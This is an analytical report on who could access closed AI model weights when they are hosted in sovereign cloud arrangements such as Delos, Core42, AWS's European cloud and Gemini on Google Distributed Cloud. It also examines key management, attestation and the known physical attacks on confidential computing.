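The code could still affect the security of weights already in Delos. If Delos repaired the platform itself, it would replace Microsoft as the company that could reach the weights through software updates. A weight owner that used attestation could withhold the key until it had approved Delos' changes to the measured software.

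Under the other agreement, Delos and Bleu are to help each other in extreme situations such as a cyberattack or a military conflict. Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances* reports that each country's technical teams would support the other's. If that support included administrator accounts, Bleu's engineers in Rennes might temporarily have access to model weights held in Germany. German rules on security-vetted staff may limit these engineers to giving advice.

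### What OpenAI, SAP and Microsoft announced

OpenAI and SAP announced OpenAI for Germany on September 24, 2025. Employees of German governments and research institutions would use OpenAI's models for tasks such as managing records and analyzing administrative data. Delos would host the service on Microsoft's technology, and SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs for AI work, according to OpenAI (2025).

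With Gemini on PREMI3NS, Google would own both the cloud technology and the weights. In OpenAI for Germany, OpenAI owns the weights, Microsoft owns the cloud technology, and Delos operates the cloud, with Arvato's staff doing the daily work. OpenAI has experience of trusting Microsoft, which already sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, but OpenAI would be trusting Delos and Arvato for the first time.

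The companies planned to launch the service in 2026, but it is unclear whether they have. There is some reason to expect a delay, since Delos's data centers weren't in production at the start of the year and its customers were still running pilots in May. A list of Azure services on Delos, published by european.cloud, includes databases, virtual machines and the Key Vault key management service but not Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. The list is undated and may be older than the plan.

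In May 2026, Germany's federal digital ministry awarded T-Systems and SVA a contract worth up to 249.6 million euros for a federal AI cloud, including GPUs, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Cloud und GovTech*. The contract doesn't rule out OpenAI for Germany, which is also meant for states and research institutions, but it gives federal ministries another place to run AI.

The assurances in OpenAI's announcement, on data sovereignty, privacy, security and legal compliance, all concern the customer's data. None of the chief executives of SAP, Microsoft and OpenAI mentions the model weights in it. Arvato Systems' *OpenAI & Delos Cloud* (2025), published a week later, covers the benefits for public authorities but doesn't explain who will administer the GPUs or protect the models. The companies may well have agreed on protections in private, since a public announcement to German officials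 would be an odd place to say that the supplier needs protection from their chosen operator.

### Inside Delos or somewhere else

If an official asks the service to summarize a planning file, an application in Delos receives the request and sends it either to a model on Delos' own GPUs or to one in another cloud.

The planned expansion to 4,000 GPUs is the best evidence that the models would run inside Delos, because a service that only forwarded requests wouldn't need that many. BSI's rule that the administration's data must stay in Germany also excludes sending it to an American data center. Microsoft's Azure data centers in Germany would satisfy this rule, but officials would then depend on machines that Microsoft runs, which the companies chose Delos to avoid.

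It is less certain that the weights would be closed. OpenAI had released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, which anyone can run on their own machines. But the "leading AI technology" promised in the announcement sounds more like the closed models OpenAI sells. The GPUs could also serve both kinds, or other companies' models.

Arvato's staff would most likely administer the GPUs, because SAP describes them as an expansion of the existing Delos infrastructure, which Arvato runs. SAP also mentions expanding later through co-location providers, which rent out space in their data centers. The providers' guards and technicians would then have some access to the building that holds the weights.

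The number of GPUs also affects how hard the weights are to protect. SAP hasn't announced the type, but if Delos installed them eight to a server, as S3NS does, 4,000 GPUs would fill 500 servers. On H100 chips, a model the size of Kimi K3 would need three servers for each copy, so Delos could keep up to 166 copies in memory at once, and an attacker needs only one of them. The weights also have to reach every server that runs the model, so a design that protects them must work automatically on hundreds of servers, each time one restarts.

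### Who could reach the weights in each design

OpenAI could reduce the risk most simply by keeping its closed weights out of Delos. The official's request would then go to servers that OpenAI or Microsoft runs, and Delos would see only questions and answers. OpenAI might eventually do this from its own data centers in Germany. Ernicke's *Deutschland-Ausbau* reported that Altman was still campaigning for them in August 2026. The weights would be no more exposed than they are today, but an American company would process German government files in readable form.

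At the other extreme, OpenAI could treat Delos as an ordinary cloud. It would store the encrypted weights there, put the master key in Delos' Key Vault and load the model onto normal GPU servers. Arvato's administrators could then read the weights from memory, and those who ran the key system might also be able to decrypt the stored files. BSI's monitoring might catch a large transfer afterwards. Until then, OpenAI would depend on security checks that German authorities carried out on Arvato's staff to protect German secrets rather than OpenAI's.

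OpenAI could hold the master key itself, outside Delos. Microsoft sells external key management for its own cloud, though it is unclear whether Delos offers it. An outside key would not stop Arvato's administrators from reading the memory of a running server.

The best protection for weights inside Delos would be confidential computing on the GPUs, with OpenAI releasing the key only after attestation. Microsoft says its confidential computing is under the sole control of "the customer", who specifies which hardware and software may handle the data. On Delos the customer would normally be a government body. This design would protect the weights only if OpenAI had that control over the program that runs the model, and the German authorities accepted a program that Arvato couldn't inspect.

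The German authorities, who audit updates before they enter Delos, might not easily let OpenAI run a program there that handles government files and depends on a key system abroad. OpenAI could let BSI read the source code and build the program independently, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for this kind of dispute. The auditors wouldn't need to inspect the weights, which could stay encrypted during the audit, because a file of numbers does nothing until a program uses it. If the auditors insisted on seeing the weights unencrypted, BSI would become another party able to copy them.

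The rules for Delos require a German operating company with vetted German staff. OpenAI might prefer to have its own engineers run the servers, but even a team from its Munich office would probably not qualify.

The table compares the designs. It leaves out OpenAI, which has the weights in every case.

| Design | Delos and Arvato | Microsoft | German authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests leave Delos for a closed model elsewhere | No access to the weights | Access only if it hosts the model | Nothing to obtain from Delos |
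| Closed weights in Delos, key in Delos' Key Vault | Can read memory and perhaps stored files | Only through an update that passes the audit | Can order Delos to hand over what its staff can read |
| Closed weights in Delos, OpenAI holds the key, no attestation | Can read memory while the model runs | The same | The same while the model runs |
| Closed weights in Delos, key release tied to attestation | Physical attacks and flaws in the chips | Any Microsoft software inside the protected machine | Little to obtain from Delos |
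| Open weights in Delos | Nothing secret to reach | Nothing secret to reach | Nothing secret to reach |

In the attested design, each server would have to contact OpenAI's key system, presumably in the United States, when it started up, over a connection that BSI controls. BSI could block the messages on that connection but couldn't read the key in them.

The connection would also bring back the problem that the November memorandum tries to solve. If an American order stopped OpenAI from serving German authorities, OpenAI would withhold the key, and the model would stop running on Delos's servers as they restarted. Delos could keep the servers running with Microsoft's code, but to keep the model running it would need its own copy of the key, which would also let it decrypt the weights.

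## Local controls on clouds the owner still runs

If Microsoft kept running the machines in Germany and a local company only supervised its work, OpenAI wouldn't need to trust a new operator. Microsoft closed its German trustee cloud in 2021, but it and Amazon have since adopted parts of the idea. In Abu Dhabi, the local company Core42 adds its own rules and monitoring to Microsoft's Azure. Amazon has set up a European subsidiary to run a separate cloud in Germany. Microsoft is starting to let Europeans supervise its engineers and hold encryption keys outside its data centers.

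These arrangements give governments less independence than S3NS or Delos would. But a laboratory that already trusts Microsoft or Amazon may prefer them, because they bring in fewer new people who could copy its model.

### Core42's rules for Azure

Core42, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, sells what it calls a Sovereign Public Cloud, which combines Azure with Core42's own control software, Insight. The Abu Dhabi government signed a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for a cloud that can process more than 11 million digital interactions a day, according to Microsoft (2025). These are mostly routine dealings between government bodies, residents and businesses.

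Core42 says that Insight has more than 200 technical controls, a dashboard for monitoring them and automated advice on fixing violations. According to a Microsoft fact sheet, it also sends alerts and includes a library of policies based on national regulations. Insight also seems able to block actions, since Core42 says in *Accelerate Digital Transformation with Sovereign Public Cloud* that it uses the software to enforce security controls.

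Insight probably uses Azure's built-in system for this enforcement, though exactly how the enforcement works is unclear. An administrator attaches policies to a customer's account, and Azure's control plane checks every request to create or change a resource against them. For example, if an employee of a health authority tried to create a database in Ireland, a policy could reject the request. A milder policy would allow it but report a violation on the dashboard.

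Such policies restrict what customers do. A Microsoft engineer who repairs a hypervisor works beneath the customer's account and doesn't need to create anything in it, so Insight probably wouldn't block or record the repair, even if the engineer could read a model's weights in memory.

Core42 probably gains little access to weights when a ministry uses a model through Microsoft's ready-made AI service. Microsoft keeps the model in its own part of Azure, outside the ministry's account. Insight might stop the ministry from sending queries abroad, but it has no obvious way to open the model's files.

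A laboratory that rented machines in Core42's cloud and loaded its own model would have more to check. Insight would need permission to read the settings of the laboratory's account to monitor it, and permission to change some of them to correct violations automatically. If the settings it could change included access rights, a Core42 employee or an intruder in Insight might be able to grant themselves access to the stored weights and the key.

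Public information doesn't show conclusively who administers the servers. Microsoft's fact sheet describes Insight as a way for government bodies to use "the Microsoft Azure public cloud", so Microsoft presumably runs the machines as it does elsewhere in Azure. Core42 would then be in a very different position from du, the Emirati telecom company that houses Oracle's technology in its own data centers.

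It is just as unclear who holds the encryption keys. Core42 promises "full encrypted control" over data in storage, in transit and in use, which could describe several arrangements. Azure customers can generally leave their keys with Microsoft or manage them in a dedicated HSM. They could also ask Core42 to manage the keys, which would make Core42 the key holder.

The UAE sorts its data into four levels, which Core42 lists as open, confidential, secret and top secret. Core42's Sovereign Public Cloud is for the lower two, and the company directs customers with secret or top secret data to its Signature Private Cloud. If a ministry wanted to use a closed model on secret files, the laboratory would have to find out who runs the machines in that private cloud before sending any weights.

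### Which models are in the UAE

Core42 says its customers can use all of Azure's products, including generative AI. As with Azure in China, that doesn't establish that the models run inside the country.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's Office programs, provides better evidence. Microsoft announced that it would process Copilot requests domestically in 15 countries. The UAE was due to get this in 2026, according to CX Today's *Microsoft Steps Up Efforts to Support European Customers’ Data Sovereignty*. To answer requests inside the UAE, Microsoft needs a copy of the model's weights there.

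Copilot relies heavily on OpenAI's models, so some of OpenAI's closed weights are probably in the UAE already or will be soon. It isn't clear which versions they are, or whether local processing has started. If Microsoft runs those machines, OpenAI is trusting the same company it trusts in the United States, but the machines are in a building that the Emirati government could enter.

### Amazon's separate European cloud

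The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. A separate European company runs it with its own staff and control plane, but Amazon owns the company. All the infrastructure and operations are in the EU, according to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*, and Amazon is investing 7.8 billion euros. Amazon plans to expand to Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal, as Constellation Research's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud available with EU AWS Local Zones on deck* reports.

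AWS designed this cloud to work independently of its other regions. Frontier's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) reports that AWS planned an exercise for October 24, 2026, in which it would isolate the cloud from its wider network. Customers would learn from it whether their machines and accounts keep working without a connection to the rest of AWS. A short disconnection wouldn't show how well the cloud would run over months without new software, and it has no bearing on what the European staff can read.

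Because the control plane is separate, many Amazon employees probably lose access. An administrator in Seattle with an account for the ordinary AWS regions would need a separate account for Brandenburg. The European company's administrators gain whatever access their work requires, so a laboratory would have to trust another group of people, though they would all work for Amazon.

Amazon could still reach weights through a software update. It writes the software for both clouds, and its European company presumably installs it. That company may test new versions carefully, but it answers to Amazon. S3NS has more reason to look for a hidden function in Google's code, because its controlling shareholder is Thales.

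Because the machines are in Brandenburg, Germany, the German government could send inspectors or an order to the company that runs them. The company's staff could comply only as far as their access to the weights allowed.

### The models in Brandenburg

Amazon has announced one closed model by name for this cloud, its own Nova 2 Lite. In *Sovereignty without compromise*, Amazon says that Nova 2 Lite and several open-weight models will arrive "in the coming months" on Bedrock, its service for using AI models. The open-weight models come from the French developer Mistral AI and from OpenAI, according to Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud*.

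Fröhlich and Söldner describe this as a broader selection, which suggests some models were already available. It is unclear which closed models customers can use now. The AWS guide to Bedrock in the European cloud refers readers to a separate list that covers all regions.

Hosting Nova 2 Lite there is less risky than hosting Gemini on PREMI3NS would be. Amazon owns the model, the cloud software and the company that runs the machines, so it doesn't need to show the weights to anyone else.

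Amazon already sells access to Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, through Bedrock in its ordinary regions. If Anthropic allowed Claude into the Brandenburg cloud, it would be trusting a new group of Amazon employees, whereas OpenAI would have to trust two new companies on Delos. The announced additions don't include Claude, but this could be for commercial reasons or because computing capacity is limited, and not necessarily because Anthropic is worried about its weights.

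The new models will run on Mantle, the software that loads models and answers queries in Bedrock. According to Fröhlich and Söldner, Amazon promises "Zero Operator Access" for Mantle. Going by the name, this should mean that Amazon's staff cannot log in to the machines and read the data being processed.

The restriction in Mantle would help a weight owner more than a rule about where staff live. But Amazon writes Mantle and could change it, so another laboratory would need some way to check the restriction, such as a third-party review like the one of AWS's Nitro servers.

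A laboratory could also rent machines and run its model itself, without giving the weights to Bedrock. Amazon's page mentions servers with NVIDIA's L4 chips, which have 24 gigabytes of memory each. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need at least 65 L4s just to hold its weights, compared with 20 H100s, so these servers are better suited to smaller models.

### Europeans watching Microsoft's engineers

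Microsoft kept its existing European data centers and changed the rules for access to them. In June 2025 it announced Data Guardian. Under the design set out in *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, only Microsoft employees living in Europe would control remote access to the systems that hold European customers' data. An engineer elsewhere would need approval from a colleague in Europe, according to heise's *Sovereign by customer request*. That colleague would also monitor the session, and Microsoft would record it in a log designed to expose tampering.

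Suppose a storage system in Frankfurt breaks down and the engineer who knows it best is in Seattle. Under this design, the engineer could still repair it remotely, but a Microsoft employee in Europe would approve the connection and watch the repair.

In ITdaily's *The four faces of sovereignty*, Callewaert, apparently a Microsoft representative, defends this by saying that Microsoft provides as much support as it can from Europe but can't have all the necessary knowledge there. Each intervention has a specific task and a time limit. Customers who use the lockbox feature can see the logs and block an intervention.

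A weight owner would need to know whose lockbox applies. If a ministry uses Microsoft's AI service, the ministry's lockbox presumably protects the ministry's files. It wouldn't let OpenAI approve or refuse access when a Microsoft engineer repairs the server that runs the model.

Microsoft has since moved at least part of the supervision outside the company. On October 20, 2026, it announced that a trusted European partner would oversee its engineers' remote logins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*). This is closer to the T-Systems arrangement, but T-Systems could refuse a request, and it is unclear whether the new partner can do more than watch.

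The oversight has other gaps. Frontier describes it as covering "qualifying" access, and Microsoft is introducing it in stages across the EU and the European Free Trade Association. A laboratory would have to ask whether its servers are included and which logins qualify.

An outside supervisor has less reason than a Microsoft employee to overlook something that would embarrass Microsoft. But an outside supervisor, like T-Systems, may find it harder to follow what the engineer is doing.

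The partner gains very little access to weights by watching, because a screen can't usefully display a terabyte of numbers. It could display a data key, which is typically only 64 characters, but the partner would still need the encrypted files. Arvato's administrators can run commands on Delos, so they are in a much stronger position to obtain weights.

Microsoft also announced Production Touch Ledger, which records the engineers' access in a log that nobody can change undetected. In logs like this, each entry usually includes a fingerprint of the one before. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The log could help a laboratory prove that an engineer opened a server, but the weights might already have been stolen by then.

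Data Guardian covers remote logins, not a technician in the building or a hidden function in an update. Callewaert said that Microsoft separates physical access from software access, and that people who can see the servers don't know what is running on them. This makes a targeted theft harder, though a thief could still learn from a colleague which servers to target.

### Keys outside Microsoft's data centers

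Azure customers could already keep their keys in a dedicated HSM in Microsoft's data centers. Microsoft says it can't access those keys, but some customers want the HSM located elsewhere. Microsoft began offering this option as a test in 2026, as described in *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*. According to Singal (2026), in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*, the service was generally available by October, and customers could keep the master key on their own premises or with a trusted third party.

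During the test, Microsoft offered external keys to approved customers in all its public Azure regions. These presumably included the UAE regions, so a customer there may be able to hold its own key regardless of what Core42 does. Customers have to supply the hardware, and Frontier notes that only some Azure services support external keys.

The service protects the data of whoever Microsoft counts as the customer. If a German agency queries a closed model on Azure, it can hold the key to its stored files but gets no key to the model's weights, which remain with Microsoft or the laboratory that developed the model. If the laboratory itself rents the Azure machines, it can be the customer and keep the key to its weights in its own building.

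In that second case, people who can copy Azure's disks and backups can't read the weights unless they can also get the data key. Microsoft's administrators could still read the weights in the memory of a running server, for the same reason as with AWS's external key store. A third party that held the key couldn't use it alone, because it would have no copy of the encrypted weights.

Microsoft is also testing Azure Confidential Clean Rooms with a limited group of customers. It uses confidential computing to let organizations work on data together without showing it to each other. A government and a laboratory need something similar, but the laboratory would have to find out whether the product covers GPUs and who decides which software may run.

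### Control panels and local machines

The Sovereign Control Panel, another of the October additions, shows customers how well their Azure accounts meet their sovereignty requirements and how easily they could move elsewhere, much as Insight monitors accounts in Abu Dhabi. A panel that only displays settings shouldn't give anyone access to weights. Microsoft planned to open it for public testing in November.

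The other addition is to Azure Local, a version of Azure that runs in the customer's data center. Stanciuc reports that a product called Foundry Local can run AI models there without an outside connection, and that Microsoft planned to release it in November too. The customer would operate these machines, so Microsoft would no longer be protecting a closed model by keeping it in its own data centers. It is unclear whether Microsoft intends to supply any closed models this way.

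### Who gains and who loses access

The table is written from the perspective of a laboratory whose closed model is already on Microsoft's or Amazon's machines. Most entries are inferences from how the companies divide the work.

| Arrangement | Who gains a way to reach the weights | Who loses one |
|---|---|---|
| Core42 on Azure | Possibly Core42, if Insight can change access rights in the account with the weights | Apparently nobody at Microsoft |
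| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Administrators at Amazon's European company | Administrators who work only on other AWS regions |
| Data Guardian | Almost nobody, though a supervisor might see a key | Nobody entirely, but engineers lose the chance to work unobserved |
| Microsoft's external keys | Nobody who lacks the encrypted files | People who can copy only disks and backups |

If OpenAI wanted to serve German officials, it could therefore keep its weights in Microsoft's German data centers, with a European partner monitoring Microsoft's engineers. The partner would be the only new company involved. On an ordinary Delos server, by contrast, Arvato's administrators could access the weights.

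This arrangement helps the laboratory only if the laboratory trusts the technology owner. A developer that competes with Microsoft or Amazon in AI might prefer an independent operator. The laboratory would also need to believe that the owner follows its own rules, because some misuse would go undetected under either Core42's policies or a European supervisor.

The host government gives up more control when the owner still runs the cloud than when a local partner does. If Microsoft stopped its European service, a partner that only monitors logins couldn't keep it running. Amazon's European staff might keep its service going for a while with the machines in Brandenburg, but their company would still belong to Amazon. Arvato would be better prepared to continue because it already runs Delos.

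Governments may limit a laboratory's choice of cloud operator. According to Frontier, the European Commission published a framework in June 2026 with 48 criteria for judging a cloud's sovereignty, including who operates it and who controls its technology. An analyst told Singal that a proposed European law would limit the use of American cloud companies for sensitive government data. If that law passes, an AI laboratory may have to accept a European operator to win some government customers, even if Microsoft or Amazon would expose its weights to fewer people.

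## Gemini on servers Google does not run

Google already delivers Gemini, a closed model, through Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), a version of its cloud that runs in customers' and partners' own data centers. It relies on the server's chips to keep Gemini's weights from the server's owner. Amazon, by contrast, is keeping Nova 2 Lite on machines that its own subsidiary runs, and OpenAI may never put closed weights on Delos.

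Google announced the plan in April 2025. GDC could be as small as one server or as large as hundreds of racks, according to Shirodkar (2025), the Google vice president responsible for it. (In November 2026 Google also announced Gemini for Cloud Dedicated, the design that S3NS runs, according to Fraga (2026), in *Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados e altamente seguros*.)

### Connected and air-gapped

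Google Distributed Cloud comes in two versions. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware, and Google manages the software over the internet. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies and has no link to Google (Sambi, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, 2026). Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025, while the connected version was still in preview (SiliconANGLE, *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*, 2025).

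With the connected version, the customer buys, installs and maintains the server, and Google supplies, deploys and manages everything that runs on it (Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*). Google therefore owns the weights and the technology and does most of the operator's work, while the customer has the server, the room it sits in and the network cable.

The value of the weights is less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro was to be the first model offered, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. But the documentation for the connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the model that became generally available on the air-gapped version in October 2026 was Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Lagonsin (2026), *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line. Google may be sending out the weights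 whose loss would harm it least, though it may also offer larger models to some customers.

The hardware limits the model's size. A connected deployment is one server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 1.1 terabytes. A model that runs entirely on those chips has to be smaller than that, so Kimi K3 wouldn't fit.

### Who may operate an air-gapped site

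Google's documentation for the air-gapped version divides the people on site into three groups. Infrastructure operators run the whole installation. Platform administrators work for the customer and decide who may use what. Application operators, also on the customer's side, build and run programs.

The infrastructure operator matters most for custody of the weights. Its staff set up the hardware, install updates, monitor the security logs and respond to faults, according to Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. They are also the system's highest-level administrators. The operator can be Google, the customer or a third party the customer trusts, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Zero Trust Strategy* (2025).

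Under the same rules, only the platform administrator can grant access to customer data. This protects the data of a ministry that has an outside company run its cloud. But Gemini's weights aren't customer data, so the rule doesn't clearly stop the infrastructure operator from accessing them.

Google says its early users abroad include three Singaporean government agencies, the Japanese telecom company KDDI and Liquid C2, an African cloud company. Samsung SDS, the Korean group's IT company, told Sambi that it uses Gemini on GDC in manufacturing. These statements don't establish who runs the machines. If one of the Singaporean agencies runs its own infrastructure, the host state also employs the administrators, and there is no independent local company between the government and the weights.

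### How the weights get onto a connected server

Suppose a bank orders a connected Gemini server. Google has published the hardware list, the network links and an outline of the attestation, but not the details of how it encrypts the weights or releases the key. Those details in the steps below are inferences from the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

1. **Preparation.** The bank buys the exact Dell server that Google specifies, runs a checking program from Google, and sends back the results with the machine's serial numbers. A Google technician then visits to install the software (Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*). Google has to trust Dell's supply chain here, and the bank has the server to itself until the technician arrives. The bank also runs the checking program on an operating system it controls, so it could falsify the results. The later steps have to catch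 an altered machine.
2. **Delivery.** The server downloads the model from Google. At the minimum connection speed of 1 gigabit per second, a model that filled all eight chips would take two and a half hours. The files should stay encrypted on the server's drives. The hardware list includes a Dell service that lets the customer keep broken drives instead of returning them, which suits a bank with confidential records but leaves any copy of Gemini on those drives with the bank. Google doesn't have to trust the bank with them as long as the key is elsewhere.
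3. **The confidential virtual machine.** The processor starts the protected machine. Google uses Intel's version of this protection, called TDX, so it has to trust Intel's processor and the firmware inside it.
4. **The GPU in confidential mode.** The processor and the GPU agree on a shared key for the traffic between them. Google has to trust NVIDIA for this step.
5. **Attestation and key release.** A small Intel program on the server signs a statement about the virtual machine, and the GPU signs one about itself. Google's attestation service checks them and, if they are in order, presumably sends the key.
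6. **Decryption.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and loads them onto the GPUs. Google now has to trust whoever can give commands inside the virtual machine.

Step 5 depends on Intel and NVIDIA to run their verification services honestly for as long as the model is in use, as well as to have made the chips honestly. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built from similar parts, in which the verifier uses Intel's online service to check the processor's signature. The verifier also checks with NVIDIA whether the GPU's certificates have been revoked, and downloads NVIDIA's list of the measurements that a healthy GPU should report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* explains that the verifier should also send a fresh random number with each request, so that nobody can replay an answer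 from before the machine was altered.

Step 6 has a weakness unrelated to chips. GDC uses Kubernetes, a common system for starting and managing programs across many machines. Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can ordinarily open a command session inside a confidential virtual machine, with full control over it. They propose releasing the key only to the program that needs it, after checking that program separately, and disabling the functions that copy a program's memory to a file.

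Google manages the software on the bank's server, so these administrators should be Google's own. On an air-gapped site, they may work for the infrastructure operator. It isn't clear whether Google has closed this route.

Google is unusually well placed to use attested key release. It owns the weights, writes the software and checks the attestation, so no other company has to approve anything. NVIDIA's guide is stricter about suppliers of confidential-computing software that don't own the model, and says they should have no keys to models in use unless they openly run a trusted key-release service. To put Claude on the same kind of server, Anthropic would have to trust Google with the key or run the key system itself.

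### The half-hour limit

The connected server must stay in contact with Google's attestation service. If it loses contact for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until contact resumes, according to Google Cloud's *how it works*.

Google can stop a Gemini server within about half an hour by ending the contact. This is much quicker than using an outside encryption key, because the server doesn't have to restart first. An accidental outage at the bank's internet provider could also stop the server, so a customer that wants a model for factory control or emergency services would need a very reliable internet connection.

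The limit restricts use of the model but does little to prevent copying. The server's network ports run at up to 100 gigabits per second. At that speed, someone who had already defeated the encryption could move 1.1 terabytes to another machine in the building in 90 seconds.

### Keys, updates and revocation without a connection

An air-gapped site can't contact Google every half hour. Google's public documentation doesn't make clear who checks the attestation there or who releases the key.

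If Google operates the infrastructure, its employees could run the key system on site. They would work in someone else's building, but there would be no separate operator that could reach the weights.

A partner-operated site needs a local key system that the partner can switch on but not change. Google could build one around a hardware security module, which GDC supports. But the ordinary infrastructure operator sets up and maintains nearly everything on site. If the operator could also edit the list of approved software, attestation would no longer prevent it from getting the weights.

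Google could also send a technician with the key whenever a server restarted. The operator would never hold the key, but a power cut at night could leave a defence ministry without its model until the technician arrived.

An isolated site can't reach the chipmakers' online services either, so somebody has to bring in copies of the certificates and the lists of expected measurements. If NVIDIA revoked the certificate of a compromised GPU, the site would presumably keep accepting that GPU until the next delivery.

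According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the site's staff download software from Google on a connected machine, copy it to a portable drive and carry it in. They then check that the file arrived unchanged by comparing its checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, with the one Google published. The checksum doesn't hide the file's contents. If new versions of Gemini arrive the same way, the staff will have a complete encrypted copy on a portable drive each time and will need only the key to use it.

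The operator also decides when to install an update. Google can write a fix for a security flaw but can't make the operator of an isolated site install it.

Google's power to revoke a model is weaker still. It can stop sending new versions, refuse support and ask for its hardware back, but it can't remotely switch off the version already installed. An expiry date built into the software or the key would help, though it is unclear whether Google uses one.

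### Cirrascale's Gemini server

Cirrascale Cloud Services, a San Diego company that runs AI servers for other organizations, announced in April 2026 that it would offer Gemini on a single Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the server can be in Cirrascale's data center or the customer's, and that Cirrascale or the customer owns it, not Google. He expected general availability in June or July.

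If a bank rented such a server in Cirrascale's building, Cirrascale's technicians would have physical access to a machine with Google's closed weights in memory. Cirrascale also adds its own software, which decides which of the bank's employees get priority and spreads the work over several servers. That software has to forward queries but shouldn't need access to the weights.

Driggers said that the model exists only in volatile memory, so cutting the power erases it. If someone tampers with the confidential-computing protection, the server shuts down, records a marker, and must go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google before anyone can use it again.

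To get a new version of Gemini, the server connects briefly to Google, over a private line if the customer prefers. For customers that can't allow even that, Cirrascale erases the server, takes it away and brings another one with the new version already loaded. (The model has to survive the trip somehow, presumably as encrypted files, if unplugging a server removes it from memory.)

Driggers' description is hard to reconcile with Google's documentation. VentureBeat describes the server as fully disconnected from the internet and from Google, but it closely resembles the server in Google's manual for the connected version, which shuts the model down after half an hour offline. Sambi wrote that the air-gapped version runs on hardware Google supplies. Cirrascale's press release mentions both connected and air-gapped deployments, according to StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings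 to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). Cirrascale may have a variant that Google hasn't documented publicly, or "disconnected" may mean that the server has no public internet connection but keeps a private one to Google.

The difference matters most after a power cut. Google's hardware list for the connected version includes six large drives for the confidential virtual machines' data, so an encrypted copy of the weights may well stay on disk. In that case, the power cut erases the unencrypted weights and the key, and the server needs the key again to restart. If the key comes from Google, the server isn't fully disconnected. If it comes from a device in the same building, Cirrascale or the bank holds that device, and Google has to be confident that neither can extract the key.

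### What the protection costs in speed

Schambach and colleagues measured a much larger performance loss than the 1 to 3 percent that Asad and Grunseid found on newer chips. They ran a small open model with 8 billion parameters on one H200 GPU, first without protection and then inside an Intel TDX virtual machine with the GPU in confidential mode. Throughput fell by 62.8 percent when the model handled one request at a time and by 35 percent when it handled 64 at once. The wait for the first token was up to 38.3 percent longer with short inputs and 11.2 percent longer with the longest ones.

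The paper also reports a 73.9 percent increase in time between tokens for single requests, which doesn't quite match the 62.8 percent drop in throughput. If each token takes 73.9 percent longer, throughput should fall by about 42 percent. The two percentages may use different baselines, but even a 42 percent drop would be large.

Model size probably explains much of the gap with other studies. Encrypting the traffic between processor and GPU adds a small delay to each token. An 8-billion-parameter model produces tokens quickly, so the delay is a large share of the total time. A model that fills eight GPUs does much more computation per token, so the delay is a smaller share. But it also sends data between the GPUs, which a test on one GPU can't measure. Configuration also affects the delay, as it did in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

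Google hasn't published a figure for how much throughput Gemini loses. If the loss were 35 percent, a customer would need about 50 percent more servers to do the same work, but it would hardly notice a loss of 3 percent.

### Attacks by someone who has the server

VentureBeat's claim that even physical possession of the server gives no access to Gemini's weights is hard to accept, given academic work published six months earlier.

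In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they defeated the current confidential-computing protections of both Intel and AMD, including Intel's TDX, which Google uses for Gemini on connected servers. The attack also undermined NVIDIA's confidential mode, because a GPU depends on the protected virtual machine that uses it. A few weeks earlier, a team from universities in Belgium and Britain had used a device costing about $50 to defeat Intel and AMD protections on servers with an older type of memory.

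Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is a poor answer for Gemini on GDC, because the encryption is meant to exclude the people with physical access, who may have the server in their own locked room for years. The answer makes more sense for an ordinary cloud, where guards and cameras keep strangers away from the servers and the customer mainly worries about software.

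The damage to attestation is more serious than the damage to any one machine's memory. If an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, the key system will send it the key. Google's attestation service could then detect no problem, and Cirrascale's tamper marker might never appear, because the hardware can only react to interference it detects.

Google has some defences. It knows the serial numbers of the servers it has approved, so it could refuse a signature from any other machine. The customer's technicians would need skill as well as equipment, and a bank that stole Gemini would risk a ruinous lawsuit for a model that Google will replace within a year or so. A foreign intelligence service might not care about the lawsuit. Google would need seals, cameras and its own staff at the site to guard against that kind of customer or intruder, or it would have to keep its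 best weights on servers it runs itself.

### What newer chips change

Asad and Grunseid's results show that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, reduce the overhead of confidential computing. Blackwell servers have been generally available on air-gapped GDC since October 2026. NVIDIA says its protections also apply against the operators of the infrastructure. That covers an administrator logged in to the server, but it doesn't address the 2025 attacks, which went through the main processor's side of the server.

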